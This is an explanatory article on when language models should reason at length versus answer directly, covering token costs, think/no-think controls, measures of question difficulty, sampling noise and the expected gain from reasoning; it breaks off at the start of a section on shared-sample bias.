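# Difficulty probes, think/no-think policies and the assumption that harder questions gain more from reasoning

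## Reasoning models, direct answers and the choice between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, sometimes for many pages, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in 2024, and as of late 2026 nearly every leading model reasons this way. Many of them can also skip the working and answer at once, which takes much less computation. For each question, the user, the application's programmer, a small classifier that runs before the model, or the model itself has to choose whether to reason or answer directly.

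### Tokens and the price of a chain of thought

The pieces of text are tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A page of English contains several hundred. To produce a token, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs, one after another. Input tokens cost less than output tokens because the network can process all the tokens of a question at once. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts under 200,000 tokens.

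A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. It helps because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so every later step can use the intermediate results already written. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that a model that answers in a single pass has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach halfway. With a chain of thought, the model can restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and drop the approach if the check fails.

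Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for reasoning tokens as they do for any other output, and reasoning can easily make up most of the bill. According to OpenAI's developer guide, one response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. At the Gemini price above, a chain of 10,000 tokens costs 12 cents, as much as 60,000 tokens of input. Anthropic charges for the full chain even though the newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default and only a summary on request.

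### Think mode and no-think mode

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer in think mode and answers directly in no-think mode. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download, one network can do both. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, in which developers add a different control word to the prompt for each mode and train the model on examples of both.

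The model's output has a fixed layout: an opening marker, the reasoning, a closing marker, and then the answer. To get a direct answer, the software can write both markers itself with nothing between them, which is called an empty think block. A language model continues the text it is given, and because the reasoning section is already closed, the most likely continuation is an answer.

No-think mode does not fully suppress reasoning. Wang and colleagues had a second model judge the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, and it found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100 percent of them. Part of that is unsurprising, since the example question they print opens with a request to reason step by step. A better sign of leakage is the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which mark a model doubling back. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's no-think answers contained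 646 of these words, compared with 83,703 in think mode and none in the answers of an older model without a think mode. The leak is therefore small. Google Cloud's *Thinking* similarly warns that two Gemini 2.5 models may still include reasoning-style text in the answer when the reasoning budget is zero. Comparing the two modes therefore usually means comparing long working with short working.

### The controls on current models

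*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of methods for switching modes, sorts the controls into three kinds: an on/off switch, levels of effort, and a numeric budget. The switch is the simplest. In *Deep thinking*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to its hosted models, it is a single parameter set to true or false, though some of the models always reason and ignore it. A numeric budget caps the reasoning tokens. According to Qwen's *Thinking*, a model that reaches the cap stops reasoning and answers immediately. Google lets programmers set Gemini 2.5 Flash's budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. A setting of 0 turns reasoning off, and −1 leaves the amount to the model.

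Effort levels are vaguer. OpenAI's run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and each model accepts only some of them. Anthropic has a similar scale from "low" to "max", which it calls soft guidance. The level affects how often and how deeply Claude reasons but doesn't set a fixed number of tokens.

Users are losing the ability to turn reasoning off or set a numeric budget for it on the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a request tries to do either, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets users turn reasoning off at "high" effort or below. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's recommended model for most reasoning work, rejects the "none" setting, and Google does not let users disable reasoning on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude still decides request by request whether to reason. It may skip reasoning on a simple request, and even the highest effort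 level does not guarantee that it will reason. The model now chooses between the modes, and the user can influence that choice but not fully control it. In Anthropic's own tests, plainly instructing Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above.

Developers also set a hard limit on total output, including both reasoning and answer. A model can use the whole limit on reasoning and return no answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI therefore advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. In an experiment with a tight limit, a question can be marked wrong even though the model was about to answer it correctly.

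### Hidden states

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text and passes it to the layer above. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state of a question's last token draws on the whole question and is available before the model starts its answer, so a small classifier can use it as input with almost no extra computation.

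Researchers have to test what such a classifier can detect in these numbers. The numbers have no labels, so researchers must train the classifier on examples, and they need access to the model's hidden states to do so. The commercial services described above return text and usage counts but not hidden states, so outside researchers do this work mostly on models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3.

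### Sampling and success rates

The software samples each token according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. To measure how well a model handles a question, researchers ask it repeatedly and calculate the share of correct answers, called the success rate. This rate applies to a particular model, mode and token limit, and a small number of samples gives only a rough estimate. If the true rate is one half, there is more than a one-in-four chance that eight samples will include at most two correct answers or at least six.

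Sampled answers can help choose between the modes even when the correct answer is unknown. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) draws two no-think answers to each question. If they agree, it returns that answer, and if they differ, it sends the question to think mode. With Qwen3-8B, the two answers agreed on 78 percent of the same 500 mathematics problems.

The usual score for a whole benchmark is accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. Some papers instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the same as accuracy.

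### Training with a right/wrong reward

Models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model answers a question whose solution the trainers already know. A program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the network to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

A bare 1 or 0 is a poor guide, because a right answer to an easy question is no achievement. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, deals with this by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i receives the score

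A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive score makes every token of that answer more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

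The reward does not depend on length. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens receives the same reward as one after 500, so a developer who wants short answers has to add a term that favors them.

### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions come up again and again:

- GSM8K: school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-style mathematics problems from secondary school, in five levels of difficulty.
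- AIME: an American olympiad-style mathematics examination with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Many papers use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.
- SWE-bench: real faults in open-source software, which the model has to repair so that the project's tests pass.

On three of these, Wang and colleagues measured the average length of Qwen3-8B's output in both modes, in tokens:

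| Benchmark | Think mode | No-think mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 958 | 4.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 2.8 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 5.5 |

The ratio is lowest on AIME because no-think answers there grow to about 4,000 tokens. It also varies widely between models. On average across the five benchmarks used by Ning and colleagues, think mode took about fifteen times as many tokens as no-think mode for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and less than twice as many for DeepSeek-V3.1.

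### Overthinking

Google Cloud's documentation unintentionally shows a model reasoning at length about an easy question. The sample request is the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, which a schoolchild can solve by noticing that the left side is (x + 2)². Reasoning takes up 886 of the exchange's 1,525 tokens. Another sample on the same page includes a summary of the reasoning for this equation, in which the model factors the expression, finds x = −2, double-checks with the quadratic formula, completes the square, and substitutes −2 back into the equation. Alibaba Cloud's sample question is "Who are you", and the model writes a long paragraph of planning before it gives its name.

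In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) describe "overthinking", researchers' term for the tendency of reasoning models to generate long, redundant text even on trivial questions, which raises the cost. They also cite several studies in which longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy.

Reasoning can be wasted on most of the problems in a benchmark. Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B used about 9,100 tokens per problem on MATH-500 in think mode and 1,700 in no-think mode, but scored no higher in think mode. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved two fewer of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval in think mode than in no-think mode. That difference is too small to call a loss, but the model did a lot of extra reasoning for no visible gain. A token limit that cuts off long answers can produce such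 a result by itself, but Lee and colleagues had the model write its final answer in a separate step, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation.

Turning reasoning off everywhere would not fix this, because other questions benefit greatly from it. Wang and colleagues found that think mode raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 24 to 63 percent. A good system would reason on the questions where reasoning changes the outcome and answer the rest directly. A selector is anything that makes this choice for each question, whether a classifier, a trained model or a line in a prompt.

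Most advice on choosing between reasoning and a direct answer is based on difficulty. Google tells developers they could turn thinking off for easy tasks such as looking up a fact, and recommends a high budget for hard ones such as an AIME problem. OpenAI describes its models as using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Lee and colleagues want a selector that avoids unnecessary reasoning on easy problems and gives hard ones enough budget to finish, and Zhu and Li want reasoning to adapt to "input difficulty". Anthropic comes closest to separating difficulty from the benefit of reasoning, describing Claude as weighing both how complex a request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Difficulty would be a poor guide to that benefit if reasoning achieved nothing on some hard questions or a good deal on some easy ones. The difficulty assumption is that harder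 questions gain more from extra reasoning, and whether it holds is an open question.

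## What it means for a question to be difficult

Researchers who write that harder questions gain more from reasoning have measured difficulty in at least five ways: by students' exam results, a rating from another model, the name or level of the benchmark, the share of the model's own answers that are right, or the amount of reasoning the model needs before it can answer. These measures often rank the same questions differently.

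### Difficulty for people

Human difficulty often comes from item response theory (IRT), the statistics behind many standardized tests. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and fits both to the record of who answered what, so that

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty, β, has an even chance of answering correctly, and a student two units above it has an 88 percent chance. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer β to a plain failure rate because it accounts for the ability of the test-takers who failed.

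On one medical exam, a question's difficulty for students was almost no guide to its difficulty for language models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams with known difficulty for students, including 667 from the US medical licensing examination, and estimated each question's difficulty for the models from their results. Spearman's correlation between the two difficulties, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.13 on the medical questions and at most 0.39 on any exam. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70 percent were answered correctly by over nine in ten models, compared with 76 percent of all the medical questions. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since models that get nearly everything right leave little difference in difficulty to rank. But *RIDE* (2025)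 also reports a correlation of only 0.34 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' error rates.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Classifiers trained on its hidden states predicted how hard problems were for students better than how hard they were for the model, and these two kinds of difficulty diverged as effort rose. The model wrote longer reasoning chains on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them easily. Longer chains were also associated with lower success rates, so chain length, a common proxy for difficulty, reflects both difficulty for students and difficulty for the model.

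### Ratings and benchmark names

Few training problems come with exam results, so developers often ask a model to rate their difficulty. For *DeepMath-103K*, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score each candidate six times on a ten-point scale written for human competitions, then averaged the scores and kept problems rated 5 or above. They then had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solve each remaining problem three times and removed those on which its answers differed, so a problem rated 9 can be one that R1 gets right every time.

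In one of the problems with that rating, the task is to find the size of the largest collection of projective planes on the natural numbers in which no two have the same structure. The answer is the cardinality of the continuum, which is written as a single symbol, and a model that has seen similar results could guess it without proving anything.

Models' difficulty ratings are also weakly related to how well students, or the models themselves, answer the questions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for students, and they predicted the rating model's own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case (here, a question the model got wrong) above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The test was a little unfair, because the prompt included the right answer and asked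 about difficulty for students.

A benchmark's name is an even cruder measure of difficulty. MATH-500 at least divides its questions into levels, but many papers treat all of GSM8K as easy and all of AIME as hard. Sun and colleagues fitted IRT difficulties to models' answers on 25 benchmarks and found that difficulty varied within each, with many questions in some ranges and few in others. A collection known for being hard can also be easy for a current model. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from sets that developers use to train reasoning models, and sampled eight answers to each from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model got about 81 percent of the problems right all eight times and 6 percent wrong all eight times. Only 12 percent were partially solvable, meaning right in some samples and wrong in others.

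### The success rate

Counting right answers measures difficulty for the model itself. With K sampled answers to question q, the estimated success rate is

ŝ(q) = (1/K) × (number of the K answers that are right),

and the model's difficulty with the question is 1 − ŝ(q). Six right answers out of eight give a success rate of 0.75 and a difficulty of 0.25. "Difficulty" with no other label means this quantity from here on.

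Lu and colleagues tested how much this number depends on the question rather than the model. They took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had failed at least once, and gave them to gpt-oss-120b with eight samples each and the same limit of about 32,000 tokens. They sorted the problems into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Changing only the model moved 32.3 percent of them to a different group.

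That figure needs care because the set contains no problem that GPT-5-nano always solved, so every problem that gpt-oss-120b always solved counts as a move. Some moves are also due to chance, and a second run of GPT-5-nano would have produced a few as well. Even so, it is clearly risky to use a label made with one model for another.

The token limit had a larger effect. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it never solved fell by about two thirds, from 33.1 to 10.6 percent. Luck explains little of the drop. In another set of samples at the 16,000-token limit, the model got a right answer on only 9.5 percent of about 1,250 problems that it had first failed eight times out of eight.

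Measured difficulty depends on the mode as well as the model and the token limit. Think mode cuts Qwen3-8B's average difficulty on AIME 2024 from 0.76 to 0.37, so a paper that reports difficulty needs to say which mode it used.

### How noisy the labels are

Sampling is expensive, and many researchers stop at eight or sixteen answers per question. Suppose the true success rate is 0.25. The chance that all eight answers are wrong is 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, so one such question in ten looks unsolvable. The chance of seeing no right answer at all depends heavily on the true rate:

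| True success rate | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The same errors occur with easy questions. A question with a true success rate of 0.90 has a 43 percent chance of looking fully solved after eight samples.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how this affects a list of hard questions. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 problems from MATH, the larger collection MATH-500 is drawn from, and called a problem hard if its success rate was at most 0.1. They used the Jaccard index to assess how well two lists made from separate samples would agree. The index is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

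With 8 samples per problem, the expected agreement was 0.63, so two lists of 100 problems would share about 77. With 16 samples it was 0.73. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 samples, and reaching 0.90 was projected to take 242. Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 samples before collecting the data, and the measured agreement was slightly higher than predicted both times, but within the stated intervals. The exact numbers apply to one small model and one threshold, and they depend on how many problems are close to that threshold, where one lucky answer changes the label.

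Chakma and colleagues checked an earlier study's list of "unlearnable" problems, which left out any problem the model had never solved in training. Sampling noise can easily be mistaken for a real difference between models. With 32 samples, two lists from one unchanged model differed about 81 percent as much as lists from separately trained copies. The rule for combining training runs affected the list even more. Leaving out problems that went unsolved in at least one of five runs gave a list of 74, while leaving out only those unsolved in all five gave 228.

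The "never solved" label also proved fragile. The earlier study's criterion had removed 218 problems as never solved, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, since only 0.43 percent of its never-solved labels changed when the number of samples rose from 16 to 24. The two studies used different models and problems, but they also differed in the number of extra attempts. A question with a true success rate of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of at least one right answer in 8 more tries and a 72 percent chance in 128. A selector loses little by treating such a question as unsolvable, though strictly it isn't.

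Pass rates measured from a few samples are less reliable for questions in the middle of the difficulty range. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability, roughly the share of variation in pass rates that reflects real differences, for single grading criteria rather than whole questions. With eight samples, it is 94 to 96 percent over all criteria but only about 71 percent over the uncertain ones. At 71 percent, even a classifier that knew every true rate would correlate with the measured rates at only about √0.71, or 0.84. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) suggests this kind of noise as one possible reason why classifiers recover difficulty for models less well than difficulty for people.

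Noisy labels do not necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues trained models on two versions of the problem set. One version removed over five times as much usable training signal as the other, but accuracy differed by less than a point, and the experiment could not show whether so small a difference was real. A classifier trained on thousands of labels can average out much of the noise, which is impossible for a rule that decides about one question from eight samples.

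### The shortest reasoning that suffices

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define difficulty by the amount of reasoning a model needs. They take a finished chain, split it into steps at the line breaks, and make the model answer after every step, starting before the first. To force an answer, they add a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the solution. The difficulty is then

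κ = b_τ, where τ is the first step after which the forced answer is right,

and b_τ is the length of the chain up to that step. If the model is right with no reasoning at all, κ is 0. If no partial chain leads to the right answer, κ is undefined.

This separates the reasoning a question needs from the reasoning a model writes. Caldarella and colleagues applied it to models that reason about images. Among the questions those models solved, κ was often 0, even on benchmarks thought to require long reasoning.

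The measure leans toward labeling questions "easy", though, because it stops at the first right answer and a long chain gives a model many chances to guess it, especially on a multiple-choice question. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost an early right answer more often on open questions (24 percent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 percent), which is the reverse of what guessing would produce. This weakens the objection but doesn't show how many of the early right answers were luck. The measure also requires a full chain and the correct answer, so a researcher can use it to label training data, but a selector cannot compute it for a new question.

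### Where the measures disagree

In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat holds all of them at once, one crossing is enough, but a model may still reproduce the seven-crossing solution to the original. The only reasoning step needed is to notice the size of the boat, so κ is tiny even if the success rate is low. The two measures also disagree when a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer and then abandons it. This happened on 7 to 14 percent of questions for the five models that Caldarella and colleagues ran on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about pictures. By κ, those questions were within reach, but the models' final answers were wrong.

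A problem that needs 20,000 tokens has a success rate of 0 under a limit of 16,000, the same as a problem the model could never solve. Lu and colleagues therefore count a problem as verified hard only if every failed answer ended on its own rather than at the limit. This check takes almost no extra work, and it matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit for their small model from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the list of hard problems changed no more than it did between two runs at the same limit.

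A human rater would call adding up forty six-digit numbers tedious but easy, and naming the mayor of a small town in 1911 nearly impossible without an archive. A model that has to answer at once will almost certainly get the sum wrong, and it will get the mayor wrong too unless the name was in its training data, so both questions can have a difficulty of 1 in no-think mode. Writing out the additions one by one can bring the sum's difficulty close to 0, but reasoning can't supply a name the model never learned.

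## What a question gains from extra computation

Telling the long sum from the obscure fact takes two success rates. Let p_N(x) be the model's success rate on question x in no-think mode and p_T(x) its success rate in think mode. The gain is

D(x) = p_T(x) − p_N(x).

Gain is near 1 for the sum and near 0 for the fact. It is negative when the model does better by answering immediately. For example, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, given one worked example in the prompt, was more accurate with thinking off than on across a set of character-level tasks, such as finding the longest string.

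Both rates have to come from the same model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, beat thinking models on the logic benchmark LogiQA2. This compares different models, so it mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

### Rescues and harms

Suppose a model answers a question once in each mode. A rescue is a wrong no-think answer that becomes right in think mode, and a harm is a right answer that becomes wrong. If the two answers are independent draws, the chances are

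rescue: p_T(1 − p_N)  harm: p_N(1 − p_T),

and the first minus the second is exactly p_T − p_N. A gain of zero can therefore mean that thinking changes nothing, or that it rescues as often as it harms.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted both on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with five sizes of Qwen3. The figures are percentages of all questions:

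| Model size | Right in no-think mode | Rescued | Harmed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.70 | 12.32 | 5.38 | +6.94 |
| 4B | 39.79 | 12.15 | 5.83 | +6.32 |
| 8B | 52.18 | 11.74 | 7.50 | +4.24 |
| 14B | 59.11 | 10.45 | 6.75 | +3.70 |
| 32B | 61.19 | 10.22 | 6.27 | +3.95 |

With the 8B model, thinking spoiled almost two right answers for every three wrong ones it corrected. Some of these changes are probably due to luck. If a question has a success rate of one half in both modes, thinking brings no gain, but with a single answer from each mode it will appear to correct a wrong answer a quarter of the time and spoil a right one another quarter. This luck inflates both counts but cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

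Chance can't explain all the differences between think and no-think mode. To build a training set, Wang, Zheng and colleagues sampled six answers per mode to each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. For the 4B model, they kept only questions where no-think mode got at least five more answers right than think mode, or where think mode got all six right and no-think mode got none. That left 5,660 questions. If the mode made no difference to any question, chance would produce at most about 260.

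They attribute the harms to quiz questions' dependence on facts the model has to recall. In mathematics, each step can follow from the ones before, but when the model can't reliably recall a fact, more reasoning adds no new evidence and gives it more chances to switch to another answer. The chains that lost a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused". Caldarella and colleagues distinguish this "harmful" overthinking from the "verbose" kind, in which the model reaches the right answer and keeps it but continues writing. Verbose overthinking increases the computation used in think mode without changing the gain in accuracy.

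Training with a right/wrong reward doesn't necessarily remove harms. If the model wrote every answer in a GRPO group in think mode, the scores can't reflect that it would have done better by answering at once. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore put answers from both modes into one group. If a share α of the group comes from think mode, the expected mean reward is αp_T + (1 − α)p_N. Before the division by the standard deviation, a think-mode answer with reward R then scores

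R − p_T + (1 − α)D.

A negative gain lowers the score of every think-mode answer to that question, and a positive gain raises it.

### When reasoning is worth its price

Let n_T(x) and n_N(x) be the tokens the model uses in the two modes, and let λ be the price of one token, measured as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. Think mode is the better choice when

D(x) > λ · (n_T(x) − n_N(x)).

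If the extra tokens cost 12 cents and a right answer is worth a dollar, the extra computation is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a right answer by more than 0.12. If a right answer is worth a hundred dollars, the increase only has to exceed 0.0012, so two users can reasonably make opposite choices about the same question.

Many systems have a fixed token budget instead of a price per token. If thinking uses the same number of extra tokens on every question, the best plan is to use it on the questions with the largest gains. Any other plan includes a question with a smaller gain than one it leaves out, and swapping the two improves it. If the number of extra tokens varies, questions should be ranked by gain per extra token, D/(n_T − n_N). This ranking can fall slightly short of the optimum when the last question needs more tokens than remain. A question with a negative gain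 should get no thinking, even if tokens are left over.

Ranking questions by gain per token puts hard questions at a disadvantage, because models write longer reasoning chains for them. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B uses about twice as many extra tokens on an AIME 2024 problem as on a MATH-500 problem, so the AIME problem needs roughly twice the gain to rank equally.

The value of a right answer can also vary from task to task. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives each software task a weight w for the damage a failure would do: 0 for a formatting error, 1 for a contained malfunction and 2 for something like silent data corruption. If every task needs the same amount of extra computation, it is best to rank tasks by w × D, which puts a task with no gain (D = 0) at the bottom even if its weight is large.

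Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, apply the same trade-off to the length of the chain. They add tokens as long as the marginal gain, the rise in the success rate from a few more tokens, exceeds the penalty for using them. To conclude that harder questions deserve more tokens, they assume that at any given length a harder question has at least as large a marginal gain as an easier one, which is the difficulty assumption in mathematical form. This assumption is very strong, although they call it mild and add that their training method does not require it. An impossible question is at least as hard as any other, and its marginal gain is zero at every length, so a set that includes one can satisfy the assumption only if no question in the set gains from more tokens.

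### The value of computation

The idea of using computation only when it improves a decision is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information. In 1968 Matheson applied that theory to the choice of what to compute, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. The field that grew out of this work is called rational metareasoning.

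In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) define the expected value of computation as the expected rise in the utility of the result minus the utility lost through the extra computation. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program can recommend at once whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator, or first refine its estimate of the probability that she is in respiratory failure. A better estimate could spare her an unnecessary ventilator, which could lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia, but the delay could lead to a cardiac arrest.

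An uncertain estimate is worth refining only if the result could change the decision. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability is above some threshold. Suppose the estimate is still uncertain, but every value the full calculation could return is above the threshold. Finishing the calculation would then delay the recommendation without changing it, which is worse than stopping early.

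*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) turns this into a program for the board game Othello. The program keeps choosing the computation with the highest net benefit until none has a positive one, then plays the move that looks best. It skips any position whose value could not change which move looks best. In a small test of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, it won six and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with the standard program's 4.6 million.

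Unlike these programs, a language model in think mode usually gives whatever answer its chain of thought leads to, with no separate step that compares it with the answer it would have given at once. In the model of Hay and colleagues, an agent that stops computing takes the action with the highest expected utility given everything it has computed. It can always keep its original choice, so computation never makes the expected result worse, leaving aside the resources it uses. A language model's gain can be negative because it usually lacks this comparison.

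Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an optimal agent computes. If each computation costs c, the expected number of computations is at most

(expected utility with perfect information − expected utility of acting now) / c.

Perfect information would raise a language model's success rate on a question from p_N, its rate in no-think mode, to 1. Extra tokens can therefore raise the rate by at most 1 − p_N, which is the question's difficulty in no-think mode. A harder question has more to gain in principle, but this limit does not determine how much of that gain the model can achieve.

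In practice a program also has to decide when to stop, without knowing how later steps will turn out. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, study a robot with several decisions to make and too little time for all of them. Under diminishing returns, where each extra second helps less than the one before, the robot should spend the next second on the decision that is improving fastest.

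Reasoning doesn't always have diminishing returns. A problem that takes 20,000 tokens to solve may show no improvement in the first 5,000, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop there. Hay and colleagues note that one-step rules tend to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, found the one-step assumption untenable in general, although their Othello program still played well with it. The full definition of the value of computation, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), avoids the problem by including the benefit of continuing optimally after the first step, minus the cost of the whole sequence. That value is much harder to compute than a one-step estimate.

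Reasoning models can spend more tokens on harder questions without spending them where they are likely to help. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed attempts by people and models at visual puzzles. Models wrote longer chains on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, but models' successful chains were shorter than their failed ones. One reading is that people give up when they see little hope and models carry on. However, the data had only one answer per model to each puzzle, so the successful and failed chains being compared came from different models. The comparison also can't show whether stopping earlier would have lost any right answers.

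### Difficulty as a ceiling on gain

Write d_N = 1 − p_N for difficulty in no-think mode and d_T = 1 − p_T for difficulty in think mode. A success rate can't exceed 1, so

D ≤ 1 − p_N = d_N.

If the model is right 95 percent of the time without thinking, thinking can raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. This maximum gain grows with no-think difficulty, which is probably much of why the difficulty assumption is appealing.

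A success rate can't fall below 0 either, so

D ≤ p_T = 1 − d_T.

Reasoning can't raise a model's accuracy on a question by more than the accuracy it reaches with reasoning, so the maximum possible gain falls as think-mode difficulty rises. If the model gets a question right only 5 percent of the time after a long chain of thought, reasoning can't have raised its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

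The gain D equals d_N − d_T, the difficulty without thinking minus the difficulty with thinking, so its correlation with difficulty depends on which of the two is used. Let s_N and s_T be the standard deviations of the two difficulties across a set of questions, and r the correlation between them. Gain correlates positively with d_N whenever s_N > r·s_T, and negatively with d_T whenever s_T > r·s_N. If the two standard deviations are equal and r is below 1, both conditions hold. From the same data, one researcher could then correctly report that harder questions gain more, using d_N, and another that they gain less, using d_T.

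Averaging no-think and think-mode difficulty removes the built-in sign from the correlation with gain. The correlation is then positive if no-think difficulty varies more across questions than think-mode difficulty, and negative if it varies less. He, Wen and colleagues used a similar average, the failure rate over 16 coding systems, and found a correlation of −0.78 with gain.

### Five questions and a budget for two

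Suppose a model has five questions to answer and enough budget to think about two, at the same cost for each:

| Question | p_N | p_T | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Without any thinking, the model can expect 2.13 right answers. The number that thinking adds depends on the choice of questions:

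| Rule for choosing two questions | Choice | Expected right answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 2 and 3 | +1.00 |
| Hardest in no-think mode | 3 and 4 | +0.57 |
| At random | any two | +0.35 |
| Hardest in think mode | 4 and 5 | −0.13 |

No-think difficulty is a useful signal here because choosing questions by it beats choosing at random. It does worse than the best plan only because it uses half the budget on question 4, which is nearly impossible. Without that question, choosing the hardest questions would give the same result as choosing by gain. How well a difficulty rule works therefore depends heavily on how many nearly impossible questions the model is given.

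Thinking on all five questions would give an expected 3.00 right answers, fewer than the 3.13 from thinking only on questions 2 and 3, because thinking makes a right answer to question 5 less likely. Difficulty and gain correlate at +0.52 if difficulty is defined by no-think answers and at −0.24 if it is defined by think-mode answers.

### The bias from shared samples

Researchers often use the same sampled answers to estimate both difficulty and gain, and this biases the correlation between the two.

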